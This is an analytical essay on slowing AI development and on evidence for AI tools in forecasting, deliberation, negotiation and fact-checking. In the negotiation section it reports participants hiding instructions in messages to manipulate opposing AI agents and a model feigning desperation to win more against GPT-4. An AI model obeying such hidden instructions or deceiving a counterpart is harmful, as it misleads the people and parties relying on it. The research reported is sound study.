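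The result depends on how much the government values a shared order. If that value is below about 0.56, the government does better by rushing against a slow rival than by joint restraint. If it is above about 0.37, the government prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race. Between those two values the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both sides will slow down only if something changes the payoffs, such as an enforceable agreement.

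Under different assumptions, the government should go slowly whatever its rival does. Suppose that when both countries rush, both finish, and humanity survives only if both systems are safe. If the two risks are independent, the chance of survival is 20%. If each country is also equally likely to lead afterwards, rushing against a rushing rival is worth 0.14, less than the 0.16 from staying out.

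The beliefs of the people in charge probably matter more than any of these refinements. A government that sees no risk of extinction would expect a payoff of 1 from rushing alone and 0.7 from a shared order, so it would rush against a slow rival. It would also expect 0.7 from a mutual race, the same as from mutual restraint, so any loss from delay would make it prefer the race. Such a government would not want an agreement even if inspectors could enforce it perfectly. A slowdown therefore requires some shared belief in the danger, as well as the means to check a rival such as China.

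### What waiting costs people now alive

Bostrom starts from the fact that about 170,000 people die every day and the possibility that a safe superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. He compares building it with risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. The operation may kill the patient, but the condition will kill them without it, so the sensible questions are whether a better surgeon will soon be available and how long the patient can wait.

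In his simplest calculation, people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, if it doesn't kill everyone, they would die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds and live another 1,400 years on average. Launching superintelligence immediately would therefore raise life expectancy unless the chance of it killing everyone exceeded 97%. That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life.

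The more useful version asks when to launch. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of death before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ the chance afterwards (1/1,400, or 0.07%). Safety research makes the risk of catastrophe shrink continuously at a proportional rate r. Waiting a little longer lowers that risk, but some people die before they can benefit. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

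(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

and then launch. The starting risk does not appear in this expression. It affects how long the wait lasts, but only the death rates and the speed of safety progress determine how much risk to accept in the end. The second column below follows from the formula, and the waits are those in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of its current level | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
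|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety research halves the risk every year, a starting risk of 80% justifies waiting only two years longer than a starting risk of 20%. Very slow progress in safety research also favours an early launch, because waiting reduces the risk very little. The wait should be longest when the risk is high and falls at a moderate pace.

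The results for slow progress depend heavily on the model's assumptions. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch at once. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best wait drops back to zero. That row of the table is too unstable to base a policy on. The waits of one to five years in the faster rows change much less under the same adjustments.

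In a later model, Bostrom lets the rate of safety progress vary. He expects it to speed up sharply once developers have a system that is ready to become superintelligent, because researchers can then test that system and use its abilities in their work. The easy gains might last weeks or months, and somewhat slower ones about a year. So the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

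This argument supports slowing down once developers have the dangerous system, which conflicts with the usual demand to stop before anyone builds it. It depends on developers being able to study such a powerful system without losing control of it, and still being willing to wait once they have it. If either condition fails, the most productive period for safety research may never come.

In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the welfare of people now alive, a choice that drew strong criticism. In the online discussion of the paper, Jan Kulveit objected that living people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another critic thought the ethical framework more or less settled the answer in advance. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one respectable moral view implies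 and does not endorse it as the whole truth. He also noted that concern for one's parents, who have less time left, is a reason to launch superintelligence earlier. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

Among people now alive, the old and the sick gain most from an early launch, since they may not survive a long delay, while the young and healthy can wait for the risk to fall. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst-off, as some policy analysts do, would favour an even earlier launch.

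### What changes when future people count

Carlsmith accepts the structure of Bostrom's calculation but disputes one of its inputs. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75%, less than a third of Bostrom's 2.5%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, using 0.75% instead of 2.5% in Bostrom's formula lengthens the best wait from 9 years to 20.

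The right figure depends on the length of the delay. Over the next few years, about 0.75% of people would die each year while waiting. Over several decades, the people now alive would age and their death rate would rise, so the right figure for a long delay is somewhere between the two.

Carlsmith then adds the risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, which he puts at 0.1% a year, or about 10% over a century. If safe superintelligence would remove both this risk and ordinary death, another year of waiting must lower the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile, depending on how much future people count.

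For someone who cares only about people now alive, a year's delay means a loss of roughly 0.85 points, with 0.75 from ordinary deaths and 0.1 from other catastrophes. For someone who cares only whether humanity has a long future, ordinary deaths barely affect the total, and the loss is 0.1 points. The next table combines the two views. Its last column assumes that the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year.

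| Weight on humanity's long-term survival | Yearly fall in AI risk needed to justify waiting | How long waiting stays worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.85 points | about 8 years |
| 50% | 0.48 points | about 14 years |
| 90% | 0.18 points | about 23 years |
| 100% | 0.10 points | about 28 years |

These calculations are rough, and safety research is unlikely to improve so steadily for 28 years. But even the first row allows for a delay of several years, so the two moral views differ much more on a long moratorium than on a short one. Carlsmith concludes that a delay of at least a few years would probably be worth it in a well-coordinated world.

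The background danger may not stay at 0.1% a year. If AI already in use made biological weapons easier to produce and other existential risk rose to 1% a year, the longest delay in the table would shrink from 28 years to about 7. AI tools that lowered such risks during the delay would raise that figure again. Carlsmith also doubts that superintelligence would immediately remove every other danger. If it didn't, delaying it would add less risk.

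Because waiting also does harm, he criticises advocates who would pause over a 1% risk without asking how fast it is falling, or who demand something like a formal proof of safety before development resumes. Binder (2021) had earlier studied the same trade-off for humanity as a whole in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, and was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent. Binder also noted that people who mainly value their own survival should accept larger risks than humanity should, so better safety techniques may lead them to launch sooner, without necessarily reducing the total risk.

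### Could faster growth be safer?

Some growth economists have found conditions in which speeding up technology lowers the total risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 working paper *Existential Risk and Growth* models an economy whose inventors can work either on ordinary technology or on safety. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the model, a larger economy is more dangerous in any given year, other things being equal. But as people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive as much as ever, so they move more of their effort into safety, and eventually the danger declines. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calls this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the curve some economists draw for pollution and income.

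Faster growth can then help by shortening the dangerous middle period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society needs 100 years to become rich enough to be safe and runs a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year until then. Its total risk is 18%. If it grows twice as fast, it needs only 50 years, and even if the faster growth raises the yearly risk to 0.3%, the total risk falls to 14%. Doubling the growth rate would increase the total risk only if it also roughly doubled the yearly risk or worse.

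How far Aschenbrenner's argument applies to AI depends on Bostrom's distinction between the risk of remaining in a dangerous state and the risk of making a dangerous transition. Faster growth shortens the time a society spends exposed to nuclear war or engineered viruses. But the main risk from superintelligence comes from launching it, and launching it sooner leaves less time to make it safe. The argument therefore supports faster growth in general, and faster work on safety, more clearly than it supports faster frontier AI.

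The model also depends on society responding to the danger once it is rich enough. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that a coordination failure could prevent this. It adds that an advanced AI system's values might become fixed before anyone realises that rising consumption is adding to the risk, and the system might then neglect to reduce that risk.

Charles Jones, another growth economist, addressed AI directly in 2024. In Bostrom's summary, Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If the AI also lowers mortality, society should tolerate much more risk, for much the same reason as in Bostrom's own model.

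### Concentrated power

All these calculations assume a delay has no effects apart from the time it takes. Somebody would have to run a real slowdown, and the harm Carlsmith worries about most is that it would put too much power in too few hands.

He is not very worried about regulation within one country. An aviation regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft without building any itself, and several manufacturers can keep competing. An AI regulator could similarly approve or refuse the next stage of development without controlling the resulting systems.

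The arrangement is harder to copy between countries. Judging whether an American system is safe might require access to its most valuable technical secrets, and the US government would expect any international inspection body with Chinese staff to leak them. Countries could merge their rival projects and share everything, or one country could become strong enough to impose the rules on the rest. Either solution would leave the world's most powerful technology under one authority. Bostrom adds that a pause with an exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes, which have less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety research.

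But unrestrained development can concentrate power too. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* describes how recursive self-improvement could cause this. While progress is steady, a laboratory one year behind stays about one year behind. If the leader's research suddenly speeds up, the gap widens. A laboratory three months ahead whose research then runs ten times faster would make 30 months of progress before its rival reached the point where the speedup began. Slowing recursive self-improvement would help keep the two laboratories close together.

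Whether a slowdown makes the problem better or worse therefore depends on who controls it. A company can use up its own lead on safety work without new authority over anyone else. For international arrangements, Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies whose powers expire on a set date. Even Barnett and Scher, who want a worldwide halt, rate its risk of locking in a bad political order as middling, the same as for the present approach and lower than for a race led by the American government. Carlsmith also thinks safety advocates have been too reluctant to admit that a slowdown could make democracies lose their lead over authoritarian states.

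### Progress that piles up

During a ban on large training runs, engineers could keep making better chips and algorithms. When the ban ended, developers could use several years of improvements at once. AI researchers call this stored-up potential an overhang.

The jump in AI training after a pause could be large. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. Over a two-year pause it would halve three times, so the same chips would do eight times as much. If the supply of chips also quadrupled (an invented figure), the first training run after the pause could be effectively 32 times as large as the last one before it. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies* explains that this might be worse than steady growth because safety researchers would have had less time with the most advanced models,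 and the public less time to get used to each level of capability.

The calculation assumes that research continues at full speed without the large runs, which is doubtful. Algorithm research needs a lot of computing power for experiments, so Carlsmith expects it to slow during a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models. In one, developers return to the level they would have reached anyway, and in the other they resume at the old rate and the pause delays everything by its full length. The actual outcome would probably fall between the two. AI progress also speeds up further progress, and a pause would interrupt this feedback, making a full recovery less likely. If developers recovered half the lost progress, a two-year pause would still delay later systems by a year.

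How the limits end also matters. Carlsmith would prefer checks that stay in place at every new level of capability, and thinks it is a mistake to picture one long pause after which the race resumes unchanged. A regulator could require a safety review after each of the five doublings in a 32-fold increase. That would remove much of the danger of a sudden jump, as long as the regulator still had the authority to enforce the reviews when impatient developers had new chips waiting.

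### Backlash

Bostrom lists several ways a campaign for a slowdown could also fail and make later action harder. Governments might pause too early, decide that it was pointless, and refuse to pause again when it would help. Or they might ignore the warnings, and if no disaster followed, the people who gave them would lose credibility. AI companies might unite against the campaign and push safety researchers aside. In the worst cases, some campaigners might turn violent, and opinion might become so polarised that legislators could no longer pass careful rules.

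The last of these is more than a theoretical worry. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses an attack on an AI company's chief executive, which people in the AI safety movement condemned and some of the wider public celebrated. It suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anger into ordinary politics. One attack cannot establish that cause, but if the explanation is right, the remedy is to organise better rather than to stop raising the alarm.

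Tying a slowdown to evidence would reduce the danger of acting too early. Developers and governments could agree in advance that particular test results would trigger a pause, instead of guessing the right date. Failed campaigns can also have useful effects. Bostrom mentions that a rejected call for a pause might lead to more money for safety research as a milder alternative. He also thinks that people who raise the alarm are discredited when their campaign fails and no catastrophe follows. That happened with the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, yet three years later the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for the industry to pace its work.

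## Do AI tools help people forecast, deliberate and negotiate?

The case for governance tools depends on whether the tools work. Researchers have tested AI forecasting most thoroughly, because they can check forecasts against what happens. They have tested tools for deliberation, negotiation and fact-checking mostly on volunteers with little to lose. Some of this evidence comes from controlled trials, which compare a tool with an alternative under the same conditions. The rest comes from demonstrations, in which a tool does something useful but nobody knows what would have happened without it.

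### Forecasting against the best people

Superforecasters are people with exceptionally accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

The forecasting platform Metaculus has run the most direct live comparison between AI systems and people of roughly this standard. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its Pro Forecasters, a selected group with strong records, by mid-2027. In the spring tournament, 173 bots answered 297 questions about events due within months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It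 then chose the ten bots that had done best on the questions the Pros didn't answer and combined their forecasts into one. It also combined the Pros' forecasts into one.

The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the Pros'. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the true outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, for instance 65% where the Pros gave 80%.

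| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that two equally good teams would show a gap as large as the summer one about 94% of the time. That doesn't prove the teams are equal. The spring result, for example, was compatible with the bots being almost five points behind or more than two points ahead. But the Pros no longer have the large lead they held in mid-2025.

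Only the best bots have caught up with the Pros. When Wilson combined all 274 summer entrants, the score fell to −12.08. The Pros still took the top four places in the individual ranking, although they held only six of the top ten in summer, down from nine in spring. A ministry that bought an average forecasting bot would get much worse forecasts than the headline result suggests.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth. Entrants had to forecast, among other things, the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. According to the Hindustan Times, Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winning bot, which beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

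The cup is weaker evidence than the contest with the Pros. Anyone may enter, so the human field may not include the best forecasters. The scoring also rewards whoever stays closest to the truth for longest, which probably helps a program that can recheck every question daily. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with one of the AI startups, compares such results to exhibition matches. The next season runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026), so it is too early to say whether the AIs can repeat the win.

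### What parity on a benchmark means

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of questions. Software generates dataset questions from records such as share prices and counts of armed clashes. Market questions come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The best, from the startup Cassi, was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

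The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions, and acknowledges that the estimate becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although randomised trials have found that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is sound. Good Judgment's other claim, that Metaculus's Pros were still winning by a large margin, doesn't fit the 2026 results.

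Copying is a bigger problem, because ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on market questions, and an entrant can score well by repeating it. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The copier line* (Dominus 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the leaderboard, found that no entrant had beaten the market price by August, after correcting for the number of entrants tested (527). Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. So the AI and the superforecasters may be tied on these questions mainly because neither adds much to the market price.

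*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but was less accurate than the consensus in busy prediction markets. Its forecasts contained some information that the market lacked, so combining the two could help. Matching superforecasters matters for governance because most of the questions that officials need answered, such as how a rival government will respond to a confidential proposal, have no prediction market.

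The methods behind such systems are fairly simple. In *AIA Forecaster*, several AI agents search for evidence and forecast independently, and a supervising agent reconciles their answers. A final statistical step corrects consistent biases, such as forecasts that are too close to 50%. One common correction raises the odds to a fixed power. With a power of 1.5, a forecast of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 89% (odds of 8 to 1).

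Some older claims that AI had matched human forecasters came from backtests, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened. Backtests are quick to run but easy to get wrong, because later information can leak into the model's training data or search results. Live tournaments avoid this problem because the outcomes aren't known yet. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites evidence that telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome does not reliably work. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, describes a backtest on 177 questions. The AI's average error was 0.0934, against 0.0952 for a human crowd, but only after a statistical correction that the researchers did not apply to the crowd. Without the correction, the AI's error was 0.0999, and the result did not hold up on other questions.

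### Rare events and policy questions

The bots do best on questions with plenty of data and an answer due within months. In the spring tournament they beat the Pros on numerical questions and lost on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, though the comparison included only 21 numerical questions. Telling the Future describes a system that read Amharic election results in Ethiopian government files for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels for another. Such a system can do in half an hour research that would take a human forecaster days.

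Rare disasters are harder to forecast. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, tested models on quantities whose growth accelerates but may suddenly stop, such as infections in an epidemic. It used simulated epidemics, with steadily growing quantities for comparison, then real data on COVID-19, measles, house prices and hyperinflation. More capable models made worse forecasts of the accelerating quantities. They extrapolated the growth aggressively and set the upper end of the plausible range too high.

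The usual scoring can hide this mistake. Suppose two models both give a 90% chance that an epidemic will pass 10,000 cases, but one gives a 5% chance of more than 200,000 cases and the other a 5% chance of more than 20 million. If the epidemic ends at 50,000 cases, both get the same score on the yes-or-no question of whether it would pass 10,000, although the second forecast might lead a health ministry to prepare for an epidemic a hundred times larger. In the institute's experiments, the more capable models scored better on single thresholds and worse when the scoring included the extremes.

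Models can also give too little weight to extreme outcomes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared human experts' estimates of the risk from AI-assisted ransomware with estimates from language models simulating those experts. When the experts considered AI systems more capable than any yet seen, they gave more weight to extreme outcomes. The language models did not, and their estimates stayed closer to the middle. The two studies found opposite errors, so a user could not fix both by widening or narrowing every forecast.

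For governance, the most important subject to forecast is AI itself, and forecasters have done badly on it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition problems. By the second year the experts had improved, but the superforecasters still guessed too low. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' seven famous Millennium Problems that year, which the article counts among their failures.

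Many missed forecasts about AI may reflect a single repeated mistake, because progress on different AI tasks moves together. But forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, and that may be the wrong method for a technology whose abilities keep exceeding precedent. A government that relied on such forecasts to decide when to slow AI development would probably act too late.

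Policy questions are also usually conditional. A minister wants to know how likely an AI-assisted attack would be with and without a particular rule. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers told Astral Codex Ten that the systems were probably still behind top superforecasters a year later, and a new benchmark is in preparation.

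Even a good conditional forecast can mislead people about a policy's effects. Countries may adopt strict AI rules because they have just suffered an attack, so attacks could be more common where the rules are strict even if the rules work. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to measure whether AI can tell causation from correlation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what that decision caused, which governments can't do with a treaty.

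No one has properly tested AI forecasts over several years, because competent AI forecasters are too new. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that people probably still have an advantage in these longer-term forecasts.

### From a forecast to a better decision

People seem to forecast better with AI help. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) cites a trial by Schoenegger, Park and colleagues in which language-model assistants improved accuracy by 23% without making people's forecasts more alike. The trial had 991 participants, and the comparison group used a less capable model that gave no numerical forecasts. Even an assistant that the researchers had deliberately made overconfident helped. Perhaps people benefited just from discussing the question, in which case a less accurate tool might do nearly as well.

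The best AI forecasting systems may no longer need a human partner, or they may need one only for unusual cases. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) concludes that researchers still need to test humans and AI forecasting together directly. It also warns that a system searching the open web can pick up fabricated evidence. Entrants in forecasting tournaments have little reason to plant such evidence, but a hostile government would have one.

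Price is no longer much of an obstacle to getting a forecast. One from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, another startup, has already worked for the British government, but gives no result from that work.

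The strategy works only if officials make different and better decisions, which forecasting tournaments don't measure. Finnveden's hope that better beliefs would prevent "unforced errors" is still untested. A trial could give forecasts to some policy teams and not others, then compare how often each team changed its plans and how those plans turned out. Such a trial would take years for the more important decisions.

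### Agreeing on a statement

The best-known trial of AI in deliberation comes from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained a system that they named the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher of public debate. Across all their experiments, 5,734 people took part. A typical session had five steps:

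1. About five people each wrote down a private opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings and selected a statement.
5. The participants criticised that statement, and the system used their criticisms to write a revised one.

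To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers asked one member of some groups to write a statement that the others would endorse. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. After the process, agreement within groups had risen by about eight percentage points. In an evenly divided population, that is equivalent to four people in every hundred changing sides.

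These gains are modest, and the comparison was weak because the human mediators were ordinary participants with no professional training. An analysis of the text showed that successful revisions included the minority's criticisms while keeping to the majority's position. The researchers then repeated the exercise as an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, and got similar results.

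The system has limits that would matter more in a legislature. It doesn't check facts, keep people on the subject or moderate a discussion. It also selects the statements it predicts people will like most, which may favour wording vague enough to hide a disagreement. Five people can endorse a sentence about "balancing safety with innovation" and still disagree on whether to ban a particular training run. The statements' high ratings for clarity make this less likely but don't rule it out, because nobody in the trial had to carry out what the statements said.

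Participants also had little reason to lie. A delegate in real talks might exaggerate an objection to pull the text in one direction. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every voting rule that picks one winner from three or more possible options sometimes rewards a voter for misstating their preferences, unless the rule always follows one person's preferences. This applies to the Habermas Machine's rule too. Measuring how badly this would distort its statements would require testing it on people with a reason to lie, unlike volunteers discussing the voting age.

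Another trial improved conversations without trying to produce agreement. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun control for online chats. In some pairs, an AI assistant offered one person optional rephrasings that made their messages more polite or understanding. The assisted people's partners reported better conversations and became more willing to respect opponents' right to speak. There was no detectable change in participants' views on gun policy, which is reassuring for people worried about AI persuasion but also means the two sides were no closer to agreeing on a policy.

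### Consulting the public

Outside the laboratory, AI has mostly helped organisers collect and summarise large numbers of opinions. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people took part in a consultation of residents on the next 25 years of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky. They cast more than a million votes on one another's suggestions through Polis, software that finds groups of people who vote alike. Google's Jigsaw unit then used language models to summarise the results. More than 2,000 suggestions had the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them.

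The turnout was impressive for a small city, but participants chose to take part, and many of the popular ideas were probably already uncontroversial. The exercise had no comparison group, so it cannot show that AI increased agreement. The AI Objectives Institute proposed similar uses for Talk to the City, from union decisions to finding out what people in refugee camps need, but did not measure their effects.

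Two consultations dealt with rules for AI itself. In one, held in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans how a chatbot should behave. They turned the most widely supported answers into written principles and trained an experimental model on them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared this model with one trained on principles Anthropic had written. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test and did equally well on language and mathematics. This is a rare case in which researchers measured a consultation's effect on an AI system. But Anthropic decided what to ask and what to do with the answers, and the public could not oblige it to use them.

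In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry brought together about 450 randomly invited citizens in small online groups, moderated by software instead of people, to discuss fraud and false information made with AI. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud act that requires large platforms to verify who pays for advertisements. The consultation may well have helped, but public anger about scams was already strong, and there was no comparison case with human moderators. Most citizens also wanted much the same thing on this question, whereas rules that would hold back a profitable domestic AI industry would meet far more organised opposition.

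### Striking a deal

In business negotiations, the gains from AI have often gone to whoever owned the software. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot that Walmart used to renegotiate terms with 89 suppliers. Walmart had hoped to reach agreement with 20% of them, but the chatbot did so with 64%, taking 11 days on average. Walmart saved about 1.5% and gained more time to pay. Suppliers could get benefits in return, such as better protection against sudden termination, but the savings the article measures are Walmart's.

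This field demonstration had a target but no control group. It shows that companies will accept deals from a machine, but the chatbot negotiated over a limited set of terms, and Walmart's size gave suppliers a strong reason to agree. Neither condition applies to two nuclear powers discussing limits on AI training.

Experiments with language models have been larger but more artificial. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) invited people to write instructions for AI agents, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents. Warm agents, which were friendly and asked questions, did better on all the main measures. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming a larger share for their own side. Some participants succeeded with tricks that work only on software, such as hiding instructions in a message to manipulate the other agent. In earlier simulated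 bargaining games, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) found that a model could raise its payoff against GPT-4 by 20% by pretending to be desperate.

A country with a better model might therefore get a better deal or deceive the other side's delegate. Either would discourage the weaker party from using such tools. Forethought's neutral mediator is meant to reduce this problem by receiving confidential information from both sides, but confidentiality alone wouldn't stop them from lying to it.

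Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a limit on such mediators in 1983. Suppose a seller and a buyer each know privately what an object is worth to them, and each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A deal would benefit both whenever the buyer's value is higher, which happens half the time. But both can gain by misstating their values, the buyer by going too low and the seller by going too high. If both are free to walk away and nobody subsidises the deal, the best possible mediator can arrange a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter. They reach a deal in 28% of cases instead of 50%, and obtain 84% of the total possible gains.

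Even a mediator with superhuman intelligence would face this limit, because each side would still have a reason to misreport what only it knows. An AI could do better if it could check that information, for instance by reading a government's internal assessments. It would then be acting much like an inspector and would need the same access and trust. AI could still help in ways the theorem doesn't cover, such as finding good deals that negotiators miss because there are too many terms to consider.

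These trials show that AI can find and close deals under fixed rules. None of them involved governments under threat, confidential positions, domestic voters or promises that someone would later have to keep. Treaties also require each party to believe that the others will keep their word after their interests change, and negotiating skill cannot create that belief.

### Fact-checks that both sides accept

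Shared facts would make forecasting and negotiation easier, but accurate fact-checks do not always leave readers better informed. In a randomised trial, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed Americans true and false political headlines and gave some participants fact-checks written by ChatGPT, which correctly identified 90% of the false headlines. The ChatGPT fact-checks did not make participants better overall at telling true headlines from false ones, but fact-checks written by people did.

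The AI did harm by making people believe true headlines less when it wrongly labelled them false, and false headlines more when it gave an uncertain verdict. The model dated from 2023. Current models would make fewer errors, but they would also be checking harder claims than published headlines with known answers, and people may still react the same way to uncertain verdicts.

AI has done better when it writes for readers who disagree with one another. X shows a community note only if it has support from across the political spectrum. In *Supernotes*, De, Bakker and colleagues (2024) found that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never got one that qualified. They used a language model to combine the proposed notes into many new drafts. A second model, trained on millions of past ratings, selected the draft most likely to satisfy a wide range of readers.

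In an experiment with 100 posts, participants preferred the AI's note to the best human one 75% of the time. They also rated the AI's notes as more helpful than plain AI summaries, so the selection step mattered. As in the Habermas Machine, one model writes and another predicts who will approve, but the advantage over human writing was much larger here. This may be partly because the AI started from notes in which people had already done the research.

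The experiment measured whether readers found a note helpful, not whether they believed it a month later or voted differently because of it. Approval across political groups is also an imperfect guide to truth, since an accurate correction may still anger one side. The problem would be worse in an international crisis, where the evidence might be secret or change by the hour, and each government could dismiss the other's AI as a propaganda tool. The past ratings on X come from people judging public posts, and a model couldn't learn in the same way what rival intelligence agencies would both accept, because there is no comparable record of them rating each other's claims.

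## Can AI speed up governments and the building of institutions?

Agreeing on a policy is only one step in making it. Officials also have to gather evidence, draft a rule, consult the people it affects, take it through a legislature and assign someone to enforce it. AI has made some of this work much faster, but there is far less evidence that it has led any government to reach a decision sooner.

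### Sorting the public's answers

The UK government runs at least 500 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. Officials usually read a sample, list the common themes, and then read every response to record which themes it contains. The Incubator for AI, a technical team inside the government, built a tool called Consult to automate most of this work. The tool lists the themes, which officials can edit, and a language model matches each response to the list.

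The team first tried Consult on a live consultation in early 2025, when the Scottish Government asked how it should regulate non-surgical cosmetic procedures. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that officials who checked the results left the themes unchanged for 60% of answers, and the median check took 23 seconds. The tool's average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the tool misses a theme or adds a wrong one, was 0.76. For example, if an official finds three themes and the tool finds two of them and no others, it scores 0.8. The tool's 0.76 was close to the 0.81 that two human reviewers scored against each other in an earlier evaluation.

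The officials saw the tool's answers before giving their own, which probably raised the agreement. Consult was also bad at detecting gaps in its list of themes. It used the label "other" 47 times, while the officials used it 793 times, and they later realised that most of the missing themes had been on a longer list that the tool had condensed. On one question, their corrections swapped the order of the two most common themes. The officials also found approving the list of themes slow and tiring, and the 23 seconds don't include that work.

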